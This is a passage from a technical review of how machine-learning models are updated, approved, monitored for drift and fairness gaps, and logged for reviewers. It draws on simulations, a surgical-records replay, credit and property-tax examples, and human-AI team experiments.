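| BAC | 1.0 | 0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 0 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 0 | 79.9% |
| Approve everything | – | – | – | 98 | 15 | 71.1% |

Each simple rule did well in one simulation and badly in the other. When proposed models kept getting worse, comparing each one with the current model let sensitivity fall by seven points. Comparing proposals with the original model worked well in that simulation, but it allowed a large decline in the other after the models had improved from 70% to 80%. BAC and BABR made no bad approvals in either simulation, although zero in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of runs.

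The stricter policies also delayed good updates. In a third simulation, every proposal improved both measures by four points over the current model, and no rule led to a bad approval. Sensitivity ended near 80% under all the rules that allowed updates, but reached that level at different speeds. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 79.0% when the company approved everything, 77.1% when it compared with the current model and 75.3% under BAC. Delays lowered the average more when a model simply improved as its training data grew. Under BAC, the company then approved only about two updates per run, so the average was 82.5%, compared with 92.2% when it approved everything.

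Feng, Emerson and Simon concede that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. As one possible remedy, they suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### Reusing the test data

The 2019 policies use newly collected data for each test. The lender tested its candidates on the same 4,000 past loans, and many companies would do the same because good test data are expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates how reusing data can let worse models pass. The simulated developer starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse. The developer tests 50 candidates on the same 100 cases and learns only whether each one passed. It adjusts the weight on an irrelevant variable and, if the new model passes, moves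 the weight further in the same direction.

When the rule tested each candidate at the 10% level without correction, it approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

A simple correction divides the error budget among all the candidates that the developer might test. Each yes or no can lead to a different next candidate, so 15 rounds allow for 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible candidates, and each gets almost no budget. Feng, Pennello and colleagues found less wasteful methods, which pass the budget of a successful test on to later ones and account for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation where most updates were good, the simple correction approved two of 15 on average and their best method approved 5.5. That method requires the developer to specify an exact updating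 procedure in advance, much as a predetermined change control plan does.

A reviewer can apply these corrections only if the log includes every candidate, in order, and the results that the developer saw.

Companies that can simulate fresh test data can avoid reusing test data. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, did this for AI agents that analyse experiments, such as studies of whether one medicine delivers its active substance in the same way as another. They tested each update alongside the same reference analysis, on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer was no. Update number r receives a share 6/(π²r²) of the error budget set aside for updates. The first update receives 61%, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%, and the total never exceeds 100%, however many updates follow.

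In 20 runs of the medicine example, their method never deployed a version that exceeded the 5% limit on false claims. A rule that approved any demonstrated gain in power over the current version exceeded the limit in all 20. An agent can gain power by claiming equivalence more readily, which also produces more false claims. The lender cannot reliably simulate future borrowers, but it could still use a fixed reference model and a shrinking budget. *SGM* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for self-modifying programs, and warns that the guarantee needs rechecking if the measure or the data change.

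### Rerunning the lender's approval

The lender compared version 4.0 only with version 3.2, the current model. Its rule required an overall AUC gain of 0.02 and allowed each group to lose up to 0.01. Over five such updates, group B's AUC could fall from 0.69 to 0.64 with every logged update meeting the rule. Requiring overall improvement does not prevent this. *TAME* (2026), which studies approval rules for systems that improve themselves, points out that two earlier methods guarantee the average but do not limit how much any single category can lose over a series of updates.

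To check for gradual decline, the reviewer has to run the earlier approved models on the same loans as version 4.0, because their old test scores come from different borrowers. The log therefore needs to identify each comparison model by its fingerprint, and the lender needs to keep a working copy of each. The lender planned to keep version 3.2 loaded for only 90 days after 14 April. Unless it also archived the model, the reviewer could not rerun even the original comparison in October.

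She also needs the margin and proof of when the lender set it, because a margin chosen after the test can allow almost any drop in performance to pass. She needs the test loans too, or at least both models' scores and the outcome for each loan, because the two AUCs alone are not enough to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between them.

She could use these data to apply a formal non-inferiority test to group B. The margin allows the AUC to drop by 0.01, and it rose by 0.01, so the measured change is 0.02 above the limit. Passing at the 5% level would require the change to have a standard error below 0.02 / 1.645, or about 0.012. Version 4.0 probably would have failed, because each AUC has an error of roughly 0.04 and the two models' errors would have to cancel out almost entirely for it to pass.

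### When the population changes

A policy with an error budget relies on a model's past performance to predict its future performance. Feng, Emerson and Simon also tested BAC in a simulation where two models alternated as the better one. BAC approved models that looked good only temporarily and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the unchanged first model.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a method that lets the system abstain, for instance by referring a patient to a doctor, and counts each abstention as a fixed loss. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from approving everything to always abstaining, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. After each step, it multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ controls how fast the weights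 change. If two strategies start with equal weights, λ is 1.6 and their losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the weights become 58% and 42%. If the population does not change too much at once, the average loss stays below the loss for abstaining plus a margin.

Feng simulated four situations: shifts timed to come after each approval by a standard test, small and frequent shifts, a stable population with good updates, and a stable population with mostly bad updates. None of the four fixed strategies was best in every situation. A version of the method with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of them each time.

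The loss of a locked model that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years of intensive-care records. The method kept the average loss at about 0.08 and gradually learned to approve almost every update. Approving every update from the start gave a slightly lower loss, 0.075, but nobody could have known in advance that this was safe. Feng notes that without the option to abstain, none of the policies is necessarily safe when the population changes, and neither is keeping the first model.

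This method would complicate the lender's log because the method's predictions come from a weighted average of several models. A single fingerprint beside a refusal would not identify what produced the refusal, so the log would have to record the weights in force at each step.

### False drift alarms

Approval rules test the replacement model, but an update triggered by a false alarm is still unwarranted. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on which nothing changed. One was the population stability index, widely used in credit scoring, which sorts people into bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in older data. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 people a day, on about 12 days with 150 people, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between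 two cumulative distributions, averaged less than 0.5 days with a false alarm at every sample size.

A detector can also raise few false alarms because it rarely detects anything. A third detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised just as few but missed almost all of the real shifts that Singh introduced. Singh recommends stricter thresholds to reduce false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same number of alarms with and without them, so the benefit is unclear.

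The lender's alarm is unlikely to have been due to chance. If the true arrears rate had been 4.0%, chance would typically have moved the rate among 12,400 loans by about 0.18 points, and the observed gap was 1.8 points. If the lender had instead checked 300 loans a month against the same threshold of 1.5 points, chance alone would have set off the alarm in about one month in ten, and the probability of at least one false alarm in a year would have been about 70%. A reviewer therefore needs the sample size and the number of earlier checks as well as the value that triggered the alarm.

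Some tests remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that one such test raised no false alarms in the paper's experiments but took 20% longer to detect real drift. The test's guarantee restarts after each alarm, so a system that resets its detector many times can still accumulate false alarms unless it spreads the error budget over the resets. The log should also record the resets.

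### Models that change the outcomes they learn from

A model's predictions can change the outcomes that its owner later uses to test and retrain it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated retraining on such outcomes can make the predictions settle at a value that reflects their own effect, or swing between two values.

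Suppose 40% of a certain kind of patient would have a complication without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so the doctors treat these patients, and only 20% have complications. A model retrained on the results predicts 20%, so the doctors stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. The next model predicts 40% again. Every second model leaves these patients untreated, although each one fits its training data perfectly.

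If the doctors instead treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk, the predictions go from 40% to 32%, then 33.6%, and settle near 33%, between the treated risk of 20% and the untreated risk of 40%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that in a simulated recommendation system, this kind of feedback gave an initially unbiased model errors of about 0.2 in opposite directions for two groups.

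One remedy is to look only at untreated patients, but the model rated most of them as low-risk, so an overall measure such as AUC can mislead. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, recommend comparing outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. This works if, at a given predicted risk, treatment is unrelated to the outcome patients would have had without it, or if the bias from any such relationship stays constant over time.

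In the simulations, retraining also changed how often and how soon the monitor raised an alarm. With a target false-alarm rate of 10% and a stable population, the alarm rate was about 10% for a simple retrained model but 19% to 24% for a more complex one, whose predicted risks were slightly inaccurate. After a large real shift, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. After a small one, retraining often repaired the model before the alarm sounded, and fewer than half of the runs produced any alarm. When doctors treated nearly every high-risk patient, the monitor was slow to detect changes that mainly affected those patients, because hardly any remained untreated.

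The lender has a similar problem, because earlier models determined who got a loan and perhaps on what terms. Its log should therefore record which model version was in use when each part of the training and test data was generated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also require separate data for retraining and monitoring, which a reviewer can verify if the log identifies both datasets.

### Switching within a fixed set

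Some systems switch among options that people have approved in advance, which avoids the need to approve new models. *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making* (Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) tests this on investment data. The system chooses one of three goals for an investment program: high returns, a low risk of losses, or a balance between the two. It makes 61 choices, two weeks apart, and the benchmark scores each one over the following six months.

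A simple classifier estimates from recent returns which goal will do best. If the gap between its two highest probabilities is below 0.2, the system defaults to avoiding losses. At every step, the system retrains the classifier on those of the last 30 decision points whose six-month periods have ended, which leaves at most 18 examples.

| Way of choosing the goal | Hit rate | Share of steps with a switch |
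|---|---|---|
| Always avoid losses | 0.524 | 0 |
| Classifier with the fallback | 0.563 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, a language model | 0.517 | 0.590 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.615 | 0.820 |

The fallback accounted for the difference. Without it, the classifier's hit rate was 0.519, slightly worse than always avoiding losses. With a threshold of 0.4, the system used the default about three-quarters of the time, and its hit rate was 0.516.

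The evidence for an improvement is weak. The researchers report a gain of 0.039 with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.071, but they treat the 61 results as independent, even though the six-month periods overlap so much that the data cover fewer than six separate ones. The threshold of 0.2 was also the best of five they tried on the same data. The paper defines a hit as a choice within 0.02 of the best available, so the best choice in hindsight should score 1, not 0.615. They must have calculated the hit rate differently from how they describe it.

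For each decision, the system records the summary of recent returns, the chosen goal and the confidence score. A reviewer can use these to check whether the fallback rule was applied correctly. To reproduce the classifier's proposal, the reviewer would also need its parameters at that step, because the classifier is retrained every two weeks. Sakurai and colleagues propose adding a language model that can accept a choice or replace it with the default, and that gives a short reason, but they did not test this.

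## A ten-year replay of model updates on surgical records

Researchers can use hospital records to test model updates on real population changes instead of simulated ones they choose themselves. They train a model on an early year, run it on the later years in order, and update it whenever a maintenance rule requires it. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did this with records from US veterans' hospitals. They documented every update to three risk models and also measured fairness gaps by race and sex.

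### The records and the models

The study covers 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients from 2013 to September 2023. Its models predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They follow the design of the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator for surgeons and patients. The College has updated its calculator repeatedly, but according to Davis and colleagues it has not used fairness to decide when to update or to judge the updated models.

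Each model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs include the patient's illnesses, the type of operation and earlier use of care, but not race or ethnicity. The researchers trained the models on 172,345 operations from 2013. For every quarter from 2014 on, they measured the performance of two copies of each model, one left unchanged and one maintained.

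Each model issued warnings based on a single risk threshold for all patients, set at 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. Because complications are rare, most warnings are false alarms. In the 2013 test data, only 8% of the patients flagged by the pneumonia model developed pneumonia. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on the number of false alarms. A model that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate for death, compared with 78% for the actual mortality model.

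### How the maintenance rule worked

Davis had developed the rule's three parts in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* as an alternative to updating on a fixed schedule. The first is a curve that tracks how predicted risks compare with observed rates. Each new outcome shifts the curve slightly, so it mostly reflects recent patients.

A drift detector called Adwin then tracks the distance between the predictions and the curve. It keeps a window of past cases and compares the older part with the newer part. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older cases. The remaining cases supply the data for a correction. In the simulations in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, most of these cases came from after the drift began.

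Finally, a statistical test chooses between keeping the model and three kinds of recalibration. The two simpler kinds turn a predicted risk p into a corrected risk p′ with the formula

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

An intercept correction fixes b at 1 and estimates only a, which moves all the risks up or down. With a = −0.245, a risk of 3.8% becomes 3.0%. A linear recalibration also estimates b, which spreads the risks out or draws them together. A flexible recalibration replaces the straight line with a curve. The test favours the simplest correction that is adequate.

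In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) had tried the test on simulated changes. It generally recommended an intercept correction when outcome rates changed, and a complete refit when the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changed. On real hospital data, small samples led it to recommend simpler updates than later performance justified.

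The test in the ten-year replay did not include refitting as an option, so the rule could not apply the remedy for the deepest kind of change. There is a case for leaving refitting out, since *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that recalibration did better when updates were frequent, probably because a refit has to estimate more quantities from the same data.

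This kind of recalibration gives everyone with the same old score the same new score, whatever their group. Because the warning threshold stayed fixed, correcting the intercept changes the warnings just as moving the threshold would. With a = −0.245 and a threshold of 3.7%, the corrected model flags exactly the patients the old model would have flagged at a threshold of 4.7%.

### Twelve recalibrations

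| Model | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Readmission | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A third of the recalibrations came in the first year after training, and another third came in 2020, when the pandemic disturbed the rates of all three outcomes. The rule made no further changes after 2020.

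Updating kept the overall calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models steady but did not restore their accuracy. It restored both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model, but that model's sensitivity fell below its 2013 level, so it missed a larger share of the patients who would return to hospital. The copy of the readmission model that was not updated became more sensitive over the years.

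### Gaps by race

The pneumonia model gives the clearest example of fairness drift by race. In the 2013 test data, it was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Its accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, which opened a growing gap. The four recalibrations improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The article plots the later gaps and tests their trends but does not state their size.

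A single correction for all patients is poorly suited to this kind of gap. If the model has come to overestimate risk for Black patients relative to White patients with the same true risk, lowering every score reduces false alarms in both groups but leaves the relative error in place.

In the readmission model, the gaps by race stayed stable even though overall performance drifted more than in the other two models. The drift affected Black and White patients in much the same way, and updating the model made little difference to the gaps.

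### Gaps by sex

At the start, the models performed very differently for men and women. Accuracy was higher for women by 12.5 points in the mortality model, 9.6 in the readmission model and 9.0 in the pneumonia model. Women had fewer complications, and the models raised fewer false alarms about them. But the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of the women who did have complications, with sensitivity 14 and 18 points lower than for men. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy figures could conclude that the models worked better for women.

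In the copies that were not updated, the accuracy gap widened for all three models. Updating brought the gap back close to its initial size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model, and had no detectable effect on it in the pneumonia model. The article's own statistical test does not support the claim in its discussion that updating eased some of the drift in the pneumonia model.

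In the pneumonia model that was not updated, calibration stayed stable for women and deteriorated for men, so the calibration gap between them narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. In a hypothetical example of how one change can narrow the first gap and widen the second, all men have a 3% risk of pneumonia, all women have a 2% risk, and the warning threshold is 3.7%.

| | At first | Later, without an update | After an intercept correction |
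|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for men | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Predicted risk for women | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Calibration gap | 0.5 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Accuracy for men | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Accuracy for women | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The rise in men's scores makes their calibration as bad as women's, which closes the calibration gap. It also puts every man's score above the threshold, so 97% of men receive a false alarm. Among real patients, whose risks vary, the effect on accuracy is far smaller.

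The last column matches another of the study's results. Men account for about nine in ten operations, so a correction for the whole population is in practice a correction for men. Updating the real pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women, which made the gap between them wider than in the copy that was not updated. The wider gap is the better outcome because the narrower one came from worse predictions for men. The readmission model showed a similar pattern, but the widening was not statistically significant.

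### The log a reviewer would have read

A transition log of this maintenance would have contained twelve entries in ten years. For the pneumonia model, a reviewer would have found four alarms about worsening calibration, the corrections compared in the test, the one selected each time, and steady overall calibration. If someone with the authority had approved the rule, all four changes would have looked warranted.

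Results by group would also have shown the gap in accuracy between Black and White patients, which the four corrections did not close. The reviewer could then have asked why the rule allowed only a correction shared by all groups, and whether anyone had considered a refit. For the readmission model, results by group would have been mostly reassuring, but the reviewer would still have needed the model's sensitivity to see that it missed more cases as its calibration improved.

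The calibration gap between men and women in the pneumonia model was stable over the ten years when the model was updated, but shrank in a copy that was not updated. Comparing group results from before and after each update would therefore not have revealed the effect of updating. An operator who wants evidence of this effect has to keep the old model running in the background and log its results on current patients.

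The timing of the entries is also a problem. In 2023, the calibration gap between Black and White patients grew in the pneumonia and readmission models. Neither model had been recalibrated since 2020, so a log of transitions alone would have had no entries for them for three years. Group results need their own schedule, such as the study's quarterly one.

The surgeons' calculator that served as the template displays a banner about recent updates and asks for feedback, as Davis and colleagues described in 2022. They also asked how much fairness drift should lead a hospital to pause a tool, a question that a quarterly record would make practical. The replay set no such limit, so it doesn't show which of its gaps would have justified a pause.

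### Limits of the replay

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They judged many of the trends by eye and tested for straight-line trends, which can miss a gap that opens during a pandemic and then closes. They did not correct for the number of tests, but counted results as significant only below the 1% level. Nine measures, three models, two group comparisons and two copies of each model allow 108 tests, of which about one would reach that level by chance. The main findings don't depend on a single result, but an isolated result could be due to chance.

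The study compares only Black with White patients and women with men. Other racial groups were too small to analyse by quarter. Even the figures for women are imprecise, because the records contain about 3,700 operations on women per quarter and, at a death rate of around 1%, fewer than 40 deaths. In the 2013 test data, the mortality model's sensitivity for women could have been anywhere from 22 points lower to 22 points higher than for men.

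Nobody used these models to treat patients, so the study cannot show whether a wider gap led to worse care or how doctors' responses to the warnings would have changed the later data. Privacy rules prevent the department from publishing the records, but other researchers can ask Davis and colleagues for access. The code for the drift detector is public.

### Drift in other records

Staff in the same health system use the Care Assessment Needs score in practice. It ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and several offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020. The share of high-risk patients who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false positives rose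 by an estimated 18,288.

Most of this follows from the outcome becoming rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, while the score still flagged a tenth of them. If the score had kept finding the same share of true cases, false positives would have risen from 8.2% to 8.6% of all patients, almost exactly what happened. A drift alarm would have been correct, but a new model could have done little about the drift. These results cover the population as a whole, so they support the study's finding of drift but not its findings about gaps.

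*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) provides evidence on gaps from a different field, property assessment in Cook County, Illinois. Assessments there determine each owner's share of property tax. The county revalues each of three areas every three years and leaves the values fixed in between. Cheaper homes had long been assessed at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, that share was about 27% lower for a home that cost twice as much as another.

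That difference shrank to about 23% while the 2017 values were still in force. Prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, so the fixed values there became a smaller share of the market price. No model or assessment had changed, so a transition log would have recorded nothing.

The county then introduced the same machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared each area with those that did not yet have it. In Chicago, the price-related gap fell by about half, although the most cautious statistical test gives a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the model. Liu detected no improvement in the suburbs. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate. In the south, market changes had already corrected part of the problem. Prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest,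 so the new values there were too high.

A reviewer who saw only Chicago's results would have concluded that the new system greatly improved fairness, but the southern results alone gave no reason to adopt it. Liu recommends auditing when the market moves rather than on fixed dates or when the system changes.

### Updating with groups in view

Recalibrating each group separately is an obvious way to address the pneumonia model's gap. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested this on credit scores under changing conditions, including a simulated recession. Without recalibration, the approval gap by race varied between about one and three percentage points from year to year. Group recalibration reduced the gap by 2.6 points on average and left the AUC unchanged. That is nearly the whole gap, but the result may not carry over to other lenders, because if one group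 repays less often, accurate risk estimates for each group can preserve or even widen the gap in approvals.

*KAISEN* compared two remedies in 48 test runs on synthetic patients. It measured the gaps between groups in true-positive rates and in false-positive rates, and used the larger of the two. Recalibrating predictions for each group improved calibration but reduced that gap in only 19 runs, while choosing a separate warning threshold for each group reduced it in all 48. A hospital might consider such thresholds, but a US lender that set them by race would probably break fair-lending law.

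Another approach is to find the people a change has harmed most, without fixing the groups in advance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* on a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They trained the model in Nebraska and applied it in Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a subgroup covering half the population. Retraining the model for everyone raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 but harmed a smaller subgroup, where the AUC was 0.42. Updating the model only for the affected people gave an AUC of 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup. The margins of error overlap, especially in the small subgroup, so the advantage of the targeted update is plausible but unproven.

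In their second case, a readmission model lost accuracy when they moved it from one hospital to another. Their method pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the tests no longer found a significant loss from changes in the patients' recorded data, so they did not need a new model. A log's list of candidates should therefore have room for data repairs, because a rule that only allows recalibration would exclude them.

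Some methods correct a model's predictions for many overlapping groups at once, which researchers call multicalibration. According to *MCGrad* (2025), Meta uses one on hundreds of models that together make over a million predictions a second, so the computation required need not be an obstacle. Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan (2026), in *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning*, propose a version that keeps adjusting as the data change, and report unbiased predictions for subgroups in tests on energy and fairness datasets. Such a method replaces occasional recalibrations with a continuous update, so the people keeping the log have to decide where one version ends and the next begins.

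Once doctors act on a model's predictions, recalibrating it by group also carries a risk that the replay could not reveal. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that if one group systematically receives an effective treatment, the model will appear to overestimate that group's risk. Correcting this apparent error would repeat the mistake of retraining on treated patients, but for a single group. The paper proposes estimating what would have happened without treatment and comparing the predictions with that estimate. An operator who recalibrates by group therefore needs a record of who was treated as well as who fell ill.

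## Experiments and interviews on reviewing model changes

The surgical replay measured how each update changed a model's results, but nobody read the records to judge whether the updates were justified. No published experiment appears to have given people a transition log and tested whether they can tell justified changes from unjustified ones. The nearest evidence comes from experiments where people worked with updated or biased models, and from studies of what developers log. A worked example also shows the kind of explanation a reviewer might find attached to a log entry.

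### Explaining the change itself

Most methods for explaining a model deal with one version at a time. Such a method can show that version 4.0 refused an applicant mainly because of her irregular income, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether version 3.2 relied on irregular income just as heavily. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that putting two explanations side by side doesn't solve the problem either, because any retraining might have produced the difference between them. They propose comparative explanations, which explain the change in behaviour itself, using the old model, the new model and the intervention that turned one into the other.

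Suppose the lender's models add up points and approve applicants with at least 600. The applicant gets 612 points from version 3.2 and 585 from version 4.0. Irregular income costs her 20 points under the old version and 55 under the new one, while small changes in how the models score her debts and her time in her job add 8 points. The reviewer can see that the larger deduction for irregular income put her below 600, which fits the reason in the log. To find out whether the recent arrears caused the larger deduction, the lender could retrain the model once more on a fresh sample of older loans. If that model also deducted 55 points for irregular income, the recent arrears probably contributed little to the change.

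### A transition report on a medical update

Ciaperoni and colleagues tried their approach on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it further on bad medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from getting help. Then they gave it 93 descriptions of urgent medical problems and used a list of key phrases to count the answers that recommended urgent care. They treated a change of more than ten percentage points as a real shift in behaviour.

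| Model | Answers recommending urgent care, out of 93 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 29.0% |
| Trained on bad advice | 10 | 10.8% |
| Trained on correct advice (placebo) | 34 | 36.6% |
| Trained on bad advice, layer 22 patched | 21 | 22.6% |
| Trained on bad advice, layer 3 patched | 7 | 7.5% |

The fall of 18.3 points has a 95% interval from 8.6 to 29.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The placebo model had the same starting point and training settings but learned from correct advice. Its rate rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. The fall therefore came from the bad advice rather than from further medical training in itself.

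The researchers used patched models to test where in the network the change took effect. While the updated model was writing its answers, they replaced its internal activity at layer 22 of 24 with the original model's activity at the same layer. This restored 11 of the 17 lost recommendations. Patching in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate to 10.8%.

The patches are weaker evidence that the change originated in layer 22. Most of the model's computation is finished by that layer, so a patch there brings in nearly everything the original model had computed, regardless of which layers the training changed. A patch at layer 3 leaves 21 layers of the updated model still to run. Ciaperoni and colleagues recognised a similar problem in three larger models, where they avoided patching the last layer because it would reproduce the original model's answers.

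They also compared how much each word of a prompt influenced the answers. In an example about a mild headache, "headache" was the most influential word for the updated model, but "mild" had gained the most influence since the original. Someone who examined only the updated model would have missed this. A search of the training data found similar cases, including one in which a person with chest pressure spreading to the jaw was advised to relax and wait a few days.

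A second experiment, on a model with 8 billion parameters, shows why the placebo is useful. The researchers added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt. The original model then recommended urgent care more often, while the model trained on bad advice hardly reacted. A placebo model trained on creative writing didn't react significantly either, and the difference between the two trained models was well within chance, so the results don't show that the bad advice caused the weaker reaction.

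Ciaperoni and colleagues collected the results for the small model in a "transition report". It identifies both models and the intervention, states the change in behaviour with its uncertainty, and labels each finding as a correlation or an experimental result. A release committee could use the report to hold back the update, and an investigator could reuse it after an incident.

The report leaves one question open, when the behaviour changed, because nobody examined the model at intermediate points in its training. It also acknowledges that the evidence linking the change to particular medical concepts is only correlational, and that its list of relevant laws doesn't establish compliance with any of them. The measurements are open to doubt too. By the phrase count, the original model recommended urgent care in fewer than a third of urgent cases, so either it was already poor or the list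 of phrases missed many good answers. The patched model's recovery was partial by this count but complete by the safety ratings of a second language model, which gave it 3.73 and the original 3.57 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The researchers also knew the cause from the start because they had created it. An investigator who begins with a complaint would have to choose which behaviours to measure and which placebos to train. The transition report omits the approver, the trigger and any rejected alternatives, so it could support the test results in the lender's log entry but couldn't replace it.

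### When a better model makes a worse team

An update that improves a model on every overall measure can still lead to worse decisions if people have learned to work around the old model's mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that she can trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors about elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its predictions about them.

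In one experiment, paid online workers played a game about spotting defective objects. For each object, a worker could accept an AI's answer or get the correct answer and earn nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

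The game had 150 rounds. After the first 75, most workers got a new AI that was right 85% of the time. For some of them, the new AI failed only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares, and they earned more than they would have with the old AI. For others, the new AI made mistakes on objects that the old one had got right, and they earned less than workers who kept the old, less accurate AI.

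The payments can be used to calculate how much an outdated expectation could cost a worker. A worker who knows exactly when the old AI fails earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. Suppose the new AI is wrong about 15% of objects, and a third of these errors are on objects where she has learned to trust the AI. If she carries on as before, she earns 0.75 × 4 − 0.05 × 16 = 2.2 cents a round, even though the AI's accuracy has risen by five percentage points.

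Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Predictive churn, by contrast, counts corrected mistakes as well as new ones. If an old model is right 90% of the time and its successor 91%, the compatibility score can range from 0.90, if all the successor's mistakes are new, to 1, if none are.

They trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions:

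| Prediction | AUC before and after, simple model | Compatibility | AUC before and after, neural network | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

The simple credit model improved overall but got about a third of the previously correct cases wrong. Most companies retrain on proportionally far less new data, so their scores would probably be higher. The effect on people was measured only in the game, where nobody had any expertise to rely on.

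Developers can make an update more compatible by adding a penalty during training for mistakes on cases that the old model got right. If the penalty has a weight of 1, these mistakes count double. Bansal and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly with the first gains in compatibility and more with further gains. But the penalty protects the people for whom the old model worked well. If version 3.2 was right more often about group A than group B, group A would get more protection, so a log that reports compatibility should report it for each group.

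These results also matter when a reviewer looks for the cause of bad decisions. The lender's staff check borderline refusals. If they kept relying on what they had learned about version 3.2, decisions could have become worse in late April even if version 4.0 was better for every group. The reviewer would need to know when the lender told staff about the change and what it told them.

### Noticing and judging an update

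Users may not notice an unannounced update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied this in *What Lies Beneath?*, using face-recognition software that helps people identify portraits from the American Civil War. In an online experiment, each participant searched for matches to eight photographs. For each photograph, the software used a 2017 or a 2021 model, chosen at random, without indicating which. Participants found it hard to tell when the model had changed, but the changes affected how they worked and how well they did.

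In a second study, ten regular users of a real photo-identification website kept a diary for two weeks while they switched between the two models themselves. They knew which model they were using, but users in the two studies still formed conflicting theories about how the models differed. User complaints are therefore a poor substitute for a log of model changes.

The opposite error is to assume that an update must have helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a review of recorded changes. Participants watched a simple agent move around a grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls and lava. Five times, they corrected its moves and the software then picked whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with their corrections. Some of the new policies were worse than the old ones, and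 the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

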